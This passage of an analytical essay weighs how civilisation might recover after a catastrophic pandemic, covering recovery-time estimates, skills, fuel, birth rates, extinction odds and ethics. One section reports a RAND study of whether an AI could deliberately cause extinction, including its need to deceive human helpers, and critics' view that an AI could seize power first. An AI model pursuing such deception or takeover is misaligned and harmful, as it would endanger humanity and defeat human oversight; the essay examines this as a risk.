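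Rodriguez estimates how much of a head start survivors would have. She expects farming to return within years if the climate stays suitable, because people in several regions took it up independently after the last ice age. Getting from farming to industry would take much longer, which she thinks would be about 10,000 years on average without help from the old world. She divides this by factors for surviving materials, knowledge, population growth, institutions and attitudes to technology. The factors multiply to between 2.7 and 90, giving a best case of 100 to 3,700 years. Her pessimistic case starts from 90,000 years instead, on the assumption that the Industrial Revolution came unusually early by luck.

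Most of the speed-up comes from the survival of institutions and values, which she estimates would make recovery 5 to 10 times as fast, a figure she calls very speculative. Without this factor, recovery would be between 9 times as fast and about half as fast as the first time. The ranges also leave out most of her uncertainty about how long industrialisation could have taken the first time. She thinks it could have taken anywhere from 500 to 30,000 years, and applying the same factors to that range gives a recovery time of 6 to about 11,000 years. In the 2021 interview she was more confident, and guessed a couple of thousand years at the longest. By 2022 she considered stagnation somewhat more likely than when she wrote the draft, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming harder than it was for the first farmers.

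Researchers also disagree about what it means that industrialisation began only once. The philosopher Karim Jebari has argued that this makes it look harder to repeat than farming, which began in several places. *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* replies that industry spread too fast for other societies to develop it on their own. This weakens Jebari's argument but, as the paper's author admits, doesn't show that industrialisation is easy. Survivors would at least know that it was possible and roughly what it involved.

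### The case for decades

Ladish's estimate of decades to a couple of hundred years comes from a few months of research in 2019, which he published as a short list of conclusions without calculations. His definition of collapse includes the "temporary" loss of key technologies, so he already assumes they will be recovered. In reply to a direct question, he is more cautious, giving a much longer time for less than a complete recovery. He says that if less than 90% of the population died, humanity would probably return to at least 1950s technology within 500 years.

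Ladish thinks rebuilding would depend heavily on governments, because individuals, even rich ones, could not organise it on the necessary scale. His examples are Germany and Japan after the Second World War. One commenter objected that Germany had lost roughly 10% of its people and Japan 5%, compared with 30 to 60% in places struck by plague. Another asked whether he was assuming that states would still function after the collapse. Ladish expects that most states could fail only in a disaster that also killed a large part of the population, but an extreme pandemic might kill that many.

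His estimate is reasonable for a pandemic that leaves at least one large industrial region working. Other countries could then buy its machines and copy its methods, as China did. If industry stopped everywhere, Germany and Japan would be poor comparisons, because both rebuilt while factories elsewhere were still working.

### What a pandemic leaves standing

Survivors could live for a time on the stores that a pandemic left behind. Lewis Dartnell calls this the "grace period" in *The Knowledge* (2014). Its length depends heavily on the death toll. Rodriguez estimated that if half the population died, the food in supermarkets would last the survivors less than a week and grain stocks another week or two. If 99% died, the food could last for years. A higher death toll would therefore leave more supplies for each survivor but fewer skilled people.

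Refined metal may be the most useful thing survivors would inherit. They could melt down scrap from abandoned cities, which is much easier than finding and smelting ore. Some small tools would also save a lot of time. Rodriguez notes that the first precise metal screws took 200 to 300 years to perfect, but a machinist who salvages one good lead screw, the long threaded rod that guides a lathe, can use it to cut many more.

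Without maintenance, houses last a few decades and skyscrapers less than a century, while some iron and steel objects survive for much longer. Machines can fail long before the buildings around them fall down, once tyres perish or a small part breaks. Replacing tyres would require trade as well as skill, because natural rubber grows in only a few tropical regions.

The designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make a toaster from raw materials and showed how much a simple product depends on others. He smelted ore and made plastic from oil, and the toaster worked for thirty seconds, according to the Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*. Survivors would have an easier start because they could take a toaster from an empty house. They would face Thwaites's problem only when the salvaged parts ran out, so the grace period matters most as time to restart production.

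### Skills and books

Rodriguez found plenty of chemists with doctorates would survive even if 99% of people died. She thinks survivors would be certain to lose essential skills only if about 99.99% of people died. Counting surviving specialists is too optimistic, though, because industry needs them in teams. If a refinery needs five specialists with different skills and has only one of each, the chance that all five survive when half the population dies is 3%. If the country had 200 people in each of the five jobs, about 100 of each would survive, enough for 100 teams. But someone would have to find these people, feed them and bring them together, which is a strong reason to agree with Ladish about governments.

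Survivors would have to restart industry soon, while people who know how to run it can still work. If the surviving specialists are spread evenly between the ages of 25 and 65, half will be over 65 after twenty years and all of them after forty. A refinery that restarts within five years can employ people who once ran it, but after fifty years it would have to rely on what they taught others or wrote down.

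Teaching works less well in small groups. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher, and that skills last because a few become better than the teacher. A small group may have no such pupils, in which case the skill declines with each generation. Rodriguez suggests that people in the Torres Islands of Vanuatu lost the ability to build seagoing canoes in this way.

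*The Knowledge* tries to reduce this risk by explaining the principles that would be most useful to survivors. Its premise, according to Stokes (2014), is that people in developed countries have lost touch with the processes that sustain them. Much of the advice needs little equipment. Survivors who understood that germs cause disease could make soap from plant oil and ash, and save people with severe diarrhoea by giving them clean water with sugar and salt. With crop rotation, fertiliser and good tools, one farm worker could feed five other people, freeing them for other work.

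Books would be plentiful at first, since the world has about 2.6 million libraries and a pandemic would not burn them as a nuclear war might. But books rot in damp climates and under leaking roofs, and many recent technical manuals exist only on computers. Books also teach practical skills badly. Europeans mostly lost the ability to make concrete after the fall of Rome and did not fully recover it until 1824, although Roman concrete buildings were still standing. Rodriguez thinks modern libraries would prevent such a loss, but the Romans also had books, and a surviving one by the architect Vitruvius describes the volcanic ash they mixed into their concrete. Alexander Rose, the Long Now Foundation's director, argues that aqueducts are worthless without a society to maintain them. Manuals are also largely worthless if nobody has the money, materials or customers to use them.

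### Coal, oil and charcoal

Industrial societies have already used up much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?* (Lall, 2015) quotes Dartnell's view that the most easily drained oil has gone. One reader of Jehn's estimate argued that Britain industrialised only because of its vast coal deposits, and that a later society without such fuel might never do so. People also need fossil fuels for the heat to smelt metal and make glass, concrete and fertiliser. Dartnell's answer, in an essay on whether anyone could build an industrial civilisation without them, was "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult".

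Coal is less of a problem than oil. Rodriguez notes that a single American mine, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain produced in 1850. It is a surface mine, so survivors could reach the coal without digging deep shafts. This is good evidence that some regions could industrialise again with coal. Such deposits wouldn't help regions that have none and can't trade for the coal, and each year of mining leaves less of it.

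Charcoal can replace coal in many furnaces, and Brazil uses it to make iron on an industrial scale. But it comes from trees, so the supply depends on how much land people can spare from growing food. Dartnell concludes that wood and renewable electricity could support an industrial society only if its population were small enough. Matching today's energy use with traditional windmills alone would take almost two for each American. Researchers who fitted a generator to one got a little over 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, while the average American uses about 90,000 in all forms of energy and the average European about 40,000.

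A pandemic that killed most people would leave survivors with more fuel per person but fewer specialists. On this evidence, fuel depletion would probably slow rebuilding rather than prevent it, at least after a first collapse. Rodriguez is much less sure that there would be enough fuel to rebuild after several collapses.

### If survivors have too few children

Population recovery is often the most optimistic part of these estimates. In the 2021 interview, Rodriguez said that after a 90% loss the population could recover in about 100 years at the record growth rate of the 1960s, or in about 240 years at the rate of early farmers. Recovering in 240 years requires growth of almost 1% a year, roughly four times as fast as European cities grew after the Black Death.

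Both figures hold only if the population grows. A commenter on her draft doubted that birth rates would recover, and more than half of the world's countries now have fewer than the roughly 2.1 children per woman needed to keep a population steady. If a pandemic kills 40% of a country's people and women then have 1.5 children each on average, each generation is about 71% as large as the one before. For every 100 people before the pandemic, there are 60 survivors, then about 43 people after one generation and 31 after two. With generations of thirty years, *g* in the formula for population recovery is about −1.1% a year. The formula then gives a recovery time of minus 45 years, which means that the population never returns to its old size while births stay this low.

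A severe collapse might raise the birth rate, because contraception would be harder to get and parents might depend on their children for farm work and support in old age. The birth rate would be less likely to rise in a country that kept its schools, clinics and pensions, so that country could quickly recover its institutions and output per person without ever regaining its population. The smaller population could still slow the return of industries that need many specialists and customers.

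### Modelling repeated collapse and recovery

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates collapse and recovery over 1,000 years in ten imagined futures. A technosphere is all of a civilisation's technology and what it produces. The researchers study the search for extraterrestrial life, and wanted to know for how much of its history a civilisation would be active enough for distant astronomers to detect it.

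In the model, a civilisation uses up a fixed amount of its resources each year. It collapses when they run out or when a random disaster strikes. It then stays dormant for a number of years, called the recovery delay, and starts again with a share of its original resources, called the recovery fraction.

In one of the ten futures, called Ouroboros, the civilisation starts with 800 units of resources and uses 1.3 a year, so it collapses after about 615 years. It restarts 70 years later with 35% of its original stock and collapses again after about 215 years. These figures make it active for 86% of the 1,000 years, close to the 87% that the researchers report from 200 runs with slightly varied numbers. In the worst future, where the civilisation restarts after 100 years with 10% of its original stock, it is active only 38% of the time.

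The delay and the fraction are assumptions that Blanco and colleagues chose to suit the kind of government in each future, and they state that the values are "not based on empirical observation". For example, they assume that a society under one ruler would need 40 to 60 years to restart, and one under a small elite 50 to 100. The model can show what would follow from a 70-year delay, but it provides no evidence that rebuilding would take that long.

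Blanco and colleagues conclude that the recovery fraction and the rate of resource use usually matter most. They suggest that seed vaults and stores of essential knowledge could raise the fraction, and that instructions later generations could still understand might shorten the delay. However, their equations imply that, without random disasters, doubling the fraction has the same effect on the long-run share of active time as halving the delay. The range of values they tested therefore partly determines how important each one looks.

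The model also fits a pandemic poorly. Every collapse in it, even one caused by a random disaster, reduces the stock of resources to zero, whereas a pandemic would leave mines, forests and scrap metal in place. The share of technology that survives a collapse also has almost no effect on the results, because in the model a civilisation that kept nearly all its machines would wait just as long to restart as one that had lost them.

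## When a collapse becomes an existential catastrophe

A collapse becomes an existential catastrophe only if the survivors die out, survive but never rebuild, or rebuild a world that is permanently worse or that goes on to destroy itself. A society that takes two thousand years to rebuild has still recovered. Extinction is the easiest of the three outcomes to reason about, because it requires every group of survivors to die out.

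### The smallest population that could recover

A very small population may die out even with plenty of food and shelter, because inbreeding makes inherited diseases more common. Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, puts the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000 people, at most about one in eight million of those now alive, assuming roughly equal numbers of men and women.

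Her main example is the Ashkenazi Jews, about 10 million people who descend from some 350 who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their population has grown by about 1.5% a year on average. This is good evidence that a population can survive having few ancestors, but weaker evidence that 350 people could survive alone. The medieval Ashkenazim lived among much larger populations who grew food and made tools, while an isolated group of that size could lose its whole harvest to one hailstorm.

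In the 2021 interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Rodriguez thought about 300 people worldwide might be enough, provided their descendants met within a few generations. Falling below the minimum would not make extinction certain, because it only raises the risk of inherited disease.

### Deaths of 50%, 90% and 99.99%

Rodriguez asked whether a collapse would lead to extinction within about a generation. She counted an event as a collapse only if nearly all the world's industrial food, water, power, transport and government failed at once for more than six months.

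| Share who die at first | Survivors | Other damage | Expected survivors of the aftermath | Her view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | 10 to 100 million, if services fail everywhere | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and a nuclear winter | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Similar, after a war with nuclear and biological weapons | Probably tens of thousands | Fairly unlikely |

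In the mildest case, she doubts that services would fail everywhere. If they did, she expects survivors to fight over shops and grain stores until few enough people remained for the supplies to last. Sharing would then be safer than fighting, so most of the fighting would stop. She thinks more than 50 million survivors would be subsistence farmers who still had the land and skills to feed themselves. Others would have between a year and a decade to learn to do the same before the supplies ran out.

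Learning to live off the land might be harder than that suggests. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well, including the hundred or more men of the Franklin expedition in the Arctic. Rodriguez searched a popular survival handbook for the knowledge these explorers had lacked and found almost all of it. This is only partly reassuring, because hunting a seal at its breathing hole is much harder than reading about how to do it.

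Commenters on Rodriguez's essay disagreed about how many people would survive. One thought 10 to 100 million was far too low because survivors could eat the world's cattle, sheep, pigs and goats, which would provide hundreds of billions of person-days of food. For example, 300 billion person-days would feed four billion people for 75 days, long enough to reach a harvest in some places. Another worried that fear of infection would stop people from cooperating in groups larger than about a hundred, and that hungry crowds would hunt edible animals to extinction. Even so, Rodriguez cites an estimate that the Earth could feed about 10 million hunter-gatherers, and a tenth of that would still be a thousand times the minimum viable population.

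The case in which 90% of people die is harder for survivors mainly because of the cold. Rodriguez cites models in which a nuclear war between the United States and Russia cools the northern hemisphere by 10 to 30°C but the southern by only 5 to 10°C, so farming might continue in parts of Australia and New Zealand. A pandemic that killed the same share of people without a war would not cause this cooling.

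If 99.99% of people died, the 800,000 survivors might be too scattered to have children with anyone outside their own families. If they lived in groups of ten, spaced evenly across the world's land, each group would be about 40 kilometres from the next. Rodriguez expects many survivors to meet at rivers, along roads or in cities where they went to scavenge. They could also light beacons, repair radios and drive abandoned cars until the fuel spoiled after five to ten years.

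Disease adds an obstacle that other disasters do not, because survivors would at first be right to avoid strangers. If every small group avoided all the others for a generation, they might all stay below the minimum viable population. Rodriguez thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of groups would stay apart that long, since the infection would die out and larger communities could divide up their work. That seems right, but she spent only about an hour on the question, and it matters more for a pandemic than for any other disaster she considered.

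She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

### Groups that fail separately or together

Rodriguez tests these judgements with a calculation. Suppose the 800,000 survivors live in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If one group's fate does not affect another's, the chance that all die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people live in 80 groups of 10,000, each still with a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all die out is 0.99^80, or about 45%.

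The risk rises so much because the calculation keeps the failure rate at 99% while making each group ten times as large. But a group of 10,000 people could live in ten separate villages of 1,000. If each village independently had a 99% chance of failing, all ten would fail about 90% of the time, and the chance of all 80 such groups dying out would again be 1 in 3,000. Rodriguez considers 90% the highest reasonable failure rate for a group of 10,000, so the 45% result depends on a much more pessimistic assumption than hers.

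The assumption of independence is more doubtful. Let *c* be the probability of a common cause that kills every group, and let *n* be the number of groups. The risk of extinction is then:

*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.99^*n*

| Probability of a common cause | 80 groups | 800 groups | 8,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 0.03% | Practically 0% |
| 1% | 45% | 1.03% | 1% |
| 5% | 48% | 5.03% | 5% |
| 20% | 56% | 20.03% | 20% |

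With 800 groups, a 1% chance of a common cause that kills them all makes extinction about thirty times as likely. Adding more groups cannot bring the risk below *c*, the chance of such a cause. Rodriguez acknowledges that any link between the groups would make her calculation too optimistic, but argues that droughts, storms and outbreaks would each affect only some of them.

Living far from other survivors would give much less protection against a disease that persists in the environment as well as in people. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who works on biosecurity at the funder Coefficient Giving, discusses this possibility in *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I* (2026). He still thinks that even unusual biological threats are unlikely to cause extinction directly, and that existing respirators and air filters seem good enough to protect a household from the worst of them.

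A mistake about the survivors' chances would have the same effect as a common cause, because it would apply to every group. Suppose there is a 95% chance that each group's risk of dying out is 99%, as in the calculation, and a 5% chance that it is really 99.99%. If it is 99.99%, there is a 92% chance that all 800 groups die out. The overall risk of extinction is therefore 4.6%, over a hundred times the calculated 1 in 3,000. Rodriguez's conclusion holds only if it is unlikely that everyone has overlooked something that would make survival nearly impossible.

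A refuge could help if it escaped the common cause. Researchers at the University of Otago ranked 20 island nations as places where an isolated population could survive an engineered pandemic and later rebuild a technological society. New Zealand ranked second. An island has to close its borders before the disease arrives. American Samoa did this in 1918, but Western Samoa did not. If *c* is 5% and a refuge has a 50% chance of surviving whatever kills everyone else, the risk from the common cause falls to 2.5%.

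### Whether an attacker could reach everyone

The common cause could also be someone who wanted to kill the survivors. In 2025, RAND examined an extreme case: whether an artificial intelligence (AI) could deliberately cause human extinction through nuclear war, climate change or disease. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, team member Michael Vermeer calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat but says it would be hard to kill everyone with one. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population.

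More people might survive, because that estimate assumes everyone catches the disease. Vermeer expects some communities to isolate themselves once they understand the danger, and an attacker would have to find and kill them too. He concludes that extinction could not happen this way by accident. The AI would need to have extinction as its goal, control the necessary physical systems, have human helpers it could deceive, and be able to keep operating after society had collapsed. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025) summarises the full report as finding that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own.

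Critics replied that RAND had studied the wrong obstacle, because an AI, or people using one, could seize power long before killing everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. A ruler nobody could resist would have as long as it liked to find the remaining groups, and could order some people to kill others.

The critics are right that isolation protects people poorly from a lasting enemy. In the formula, such an enemy would be a common cause with a large *c*. But in their argument, disease is only one step in a conquest, and the conqueror's later actions would cause the extinction. RAND's argument still holds for a pandemic in which nobody pursues the survivors, including one that terrorists started and then lost control of.

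### Survivors who never rebuild

Humanity could also survive but never rebuild, remaining scattered farmers or foragers. Ord doubts that survivors everywhere would fail to rebuild, partly because civilisation began independently in several parts of the world. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill also expects recovery, though he worries that later generations might lack easily mined coal. Haydn Belfield considers collapse, recovery and existential risk together in a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse*. That collection compares societies that fell apart with others that survived disasters, but such comparisons can mislead about a global collapse because most failed societies had neighbours who kept the skills those societies lost.

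During a long recovery, an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption could kill survivors who still lack advanced technology, which Rodriguez calls indirect extinction. Natural events seem unlikely to do this. Snyder-Beattie and two colleagues estimated in 2019, from how long humans have existed, that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year, or less than 0.6% over a 5,000-year recovery. The estimate may be too low for people who had only just relearned how to farm, but even at ten times the risk, they would have about a 94% chance of avoiding natural extinction over that period.

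Human-made dangers could be much greater, and the length of the recovery would then matter a great deal. If there were a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster that made rebuilding impossible, a 200-year recovery would have an 18% chance of failing, and a 5,000-year recovery would have a 99% chance. However, the annual risk would probably not stay constant. Survivors without industry could not build new missiles or run advanced laboratories, so much of the danger would return only when they had nearly rebuilt.

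Civilization might also recover and collapse again, perhaps many times. Bostrom lists this as a separate way for humanity to lose its potential, but argued in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) that the cycle is unlikely to continue forever. Humanity would eventually either die out or become stable enough to stop collapsing.

To illustrate Bostrom's reasoning, suppose that in each cycle humanity has a 2% chance of dying out, an 8% chance of reaching lasting safety and a 90% chance of collapsing again. After 50 cycles, the chance that it is still collapsing and rebuilding is only 0.5%. Its chance of eventually reaching safety is 80%, because in every cycle that outcome is four times as likely as extinction.

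The result is very different if each collapse makes the next recovery harder, for instance because less fuel is left. If the chance of reaching safety halves with every cycle, from 8% to 4% to 2%, while the risk of extinction stays at 2% per cycle, humanity has only about a 15% chance of ever reaching safety. Bostrom's argument shows that the cycle is unlikely to repeat forever, but not that it would probably end in safety.

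### Rebuilding a worse world

A society could regain its factories and population without regaining its freedoms. *Odds of recovering values after collapse?*, a question posted on the EA Forum in 2022, separates the chance that technology recovers from the chance that good values and political systems also recover if technology does. Suppose technology has a 95% chance of recovering, and good values then have an 80% chance. Both recover in 76% of cases, technology fails to recover in 5%, and people rebuild technology under worse values in the other 19%. On these invented figures, studies that cover only industrial recovery miss most of the danger.

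MacAskill thinks such a loss is a serious possibility because present values may have depended a good deal on chance. He argues, for example, that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable. If democracy and equal rights also depended on unusual events, people who rebuilt civilisation might not develop them again. He suspects that values after a collapse would be worse on average than today's.

The evidence for this is mixed. After the Black Death, serfdom faded in western Europe, but lords in the east later tightened it. Survivors of a modern collapse would have books describing elections and courts, and some might remember living under them. But the first groups to restore order might be armies or well-armed gangs, who would have little reason to hold elections.

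A collapse that merely replaced democracies with dictatorships would be an existential catastrophe only if something prevented later generations from overthrowing them. New technology might prevent that, especially if it let a government watch everyone all the time.

A deliberate pandemic might make people accept such a government. Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that if a technology let almost anyone cause mass destruction, preventing disaster might require extensive surveillance and effective world government. He also recognised that these powers could help a tyranny last. A country that had lost half its people to terrorists might well choose surveillance, and later generations might be unable to reverse the choice.

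The rebuilt world might instead be more dangerous. States that blamed one another for the pandemic could rearm while they still distrusted each other. A commenter on Rodriguez's essay was persuaded that a collapse was unlikely to lead directly to extinction, but was still concerned about these later effects, which Rodriguez had left for separate research. Nobody has good evidence on how likely they are, and the outcome would depend on decisions people made long after the disease had gone.

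### Estimates of the risk

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that natural pandemics would cause an existential catastrophe within the next century, and a 1 in 30 chance that engineered pandemics would. Both figures include unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction. He presented them as rough judgements that could easily be three times too high or too low.

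On these figures, engineered diseases account for 99.7% of the total risk from pandemics. Snyder-Beattie likewise attributes more than 99% of extinction-level biological risk to technology. He thinks most existential risk from biology is indirect, for example from a death toll too high for survivors to rebuild industry. The two have written together, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

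A forecasting tournament gathered a wider range of opinion from about 170 people. Half were specialists in the risks concerned, and half were "superforecasters", who had done well at predicting short-term events. They debated the questions and could revise their answers. The table gives their median forecasts for a disease that kills more than 1% of the world's people within five years, as reported in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024).

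| Type of disease and date | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered, by 2030 | 0.25% | 1.2% |
| Engineered, by 2050 | 1.5% | 8% |
| Engineered, by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| Not engineered, by 2100 | 3.6% | 8.1% |

A death toll of 1% is about half the share of humanity that died in the 1918 influenza, so almost none of these events need be existential catastrophes. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30, or 3.3%, would require more than four-fifths of such pandemics to destroy humanity's potential if the superforecasters are right about engineered diseases, and about a third if the specialists are right. Both shares look very high, because a pandemic that kills 2% or 5% of people is far less severe than one that prevents recovery.

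Clancy calculates that the specialists' answers imply an annual death rate from these dangers 20 times as high as the superforecasters' answers, and an annual risk of extinction 140 times as high. The two groups disagree most about extinction, the outcome with the least evidence. Long discussion did not bring them to agreement. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. Their skill at predicting events a year or two ahead may not carry over to the end of the century, but people who already think a danger is large may be more likely to study it.

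In a series of essays called *Exaggerating the Risks*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who give high estimates, such as Ord's, have not produced enough evidence for them. Killing everyone is far harder than causing a terrible epidemic, and few groups have wanted to do it, let alone been able to. He thinks that anyone who claims it has a substantial chance of happening within a century should explain in some detail how it could happen.

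Those who worry most about the risk often withhold such details in case they help an attacker. Snyder-Beattie, for example, says he knows of cases in which reassuring assumptions about biological threats proved wrong, but he won't describe them publicly. They have a good reason for silence, but it means outsiders can't check the estimate. Thorstad's criticism of the precision of 1 in 30 seems sound. It gives less reason to dismiss the danger, because a lack of published evidence for a high risk is not evidence that the risk is tiny. Even a 1 in 3,000 chance, a hundredth of Ord's figure, would be far too high for most people to accept if they could prevent it.

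### Parfit's comparison

How much worse extinction is than a collapse with survivors depends partly on ethics. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes, each worse than the last: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and one that kills everybody. He thought most people would see the greater difference between the first two, but he believed the difference between the last two was very much greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth could remain habitable for about a billion more years, so extinction might prevent nearly all of human history.

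Counting only the deaths gives the opposite result. Killing 99% of today's eight billion people means 7.92 billion deaths, and killing the rest adds 80 million. Parfit's ranking depends on the assumption that the loss of future people also matters. He also had to assume that the surviving 1% would probably rebuild, or at least that their descendants would have lives of great value.

We can calculate the effect of that second assumption. Let *V* be the value of the future that humanity would otherwise have, and let *p* be the chance that the surviving 1% recover it. Leaving aside the harm to people now alive, going from peace to 99% mortality loses an expected (1 − *p*) × *V*, and going from 99% to 100% loses *p* × *V*. The second step is worse only if *p* is more than a half. If survivors had a 20% chance of recovering, four-fifths of the future's expected value would be lost at the collapse.

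Collapse can matter a great deal even to someone who agrees with Parfit. If *p* is 90%, the expected loss of future value from a collapse is a tenth of the loss from extinction. If such a collapse were also ten times as likely as immediate extinction, the two dangers would deserve equal attention. Rodriguez's work therefore matters to people who accept Parfit's argument, because her optimism about recovery makes preventing extinction more urgent relative to preventing collapse.

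The size of *V* is also open to dispute. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad points out that if humanity faces a risk *r* of extinction in every century, it can expect to survive only (1 − *r*)/*r* more centuries. Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at 1 in 6. If that risk were all from extinction and never fell, humanity could expect only five more centuries. With a risk of 1 in 10,000, it could expect 9,999. So if the risk is very high now, extinction would destroy a vast future only if the risk would otherwise fall sharply later, as Ord believes it will.

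How much someone values the future can also decide practical questions, such as whether they should want science to speed up. In one version of Clancy's model, anyone who accepts the specialists' forecasts and values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare should not want this, because the added risk of ending civilisation would outweigh better health and higher incomes. With the superforecasters' much lower risk estimates, only someone who valued the future enormously would reach the same conclusion.

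Many people do not share Parfit's view that failing to create future lives is a loss. They argue that someone who never exists has no interests to harm and cannot miss being alive. On this view, extinction is bad mainly because it harms people who are already alive, and killing all of them is only about 1% worse than killing 99%. For the last 1%, a collapse might even be worse than extinction if they faced years of hunger and violence instead of a quick death.

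Someone can reject Parfit's ranking and still care about the future. They might think humanity should continue because its art, science and families are worth preserving, yet deny that a trillion future lives count for a thousand times as much as a billion. Beard and Torres (2024) describe how early research on existential risk drew on hopes for a technological utopia, and how later work drew on longtermism, an ethical view concerned with creating as much value as possible over the long run. They also describe a newer approach that draws on disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Researchers can study how to keep people alive through a pandemic without first agreeing on how much the distant future matters.

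The disagreement affects how a government might spend money. If 1,000 people in an island refuge survived a catastrophe that killed everyone else, and they rebuilt, the refuge would have preserved humanity's future. Someone who accepts Parfit's argument might therefore pay almost any price for it. A person who counts only people now alive would value the refuge only for the 1,000 lives it saved, and would probably rather buy respirators for the workers who keep a city's water running.
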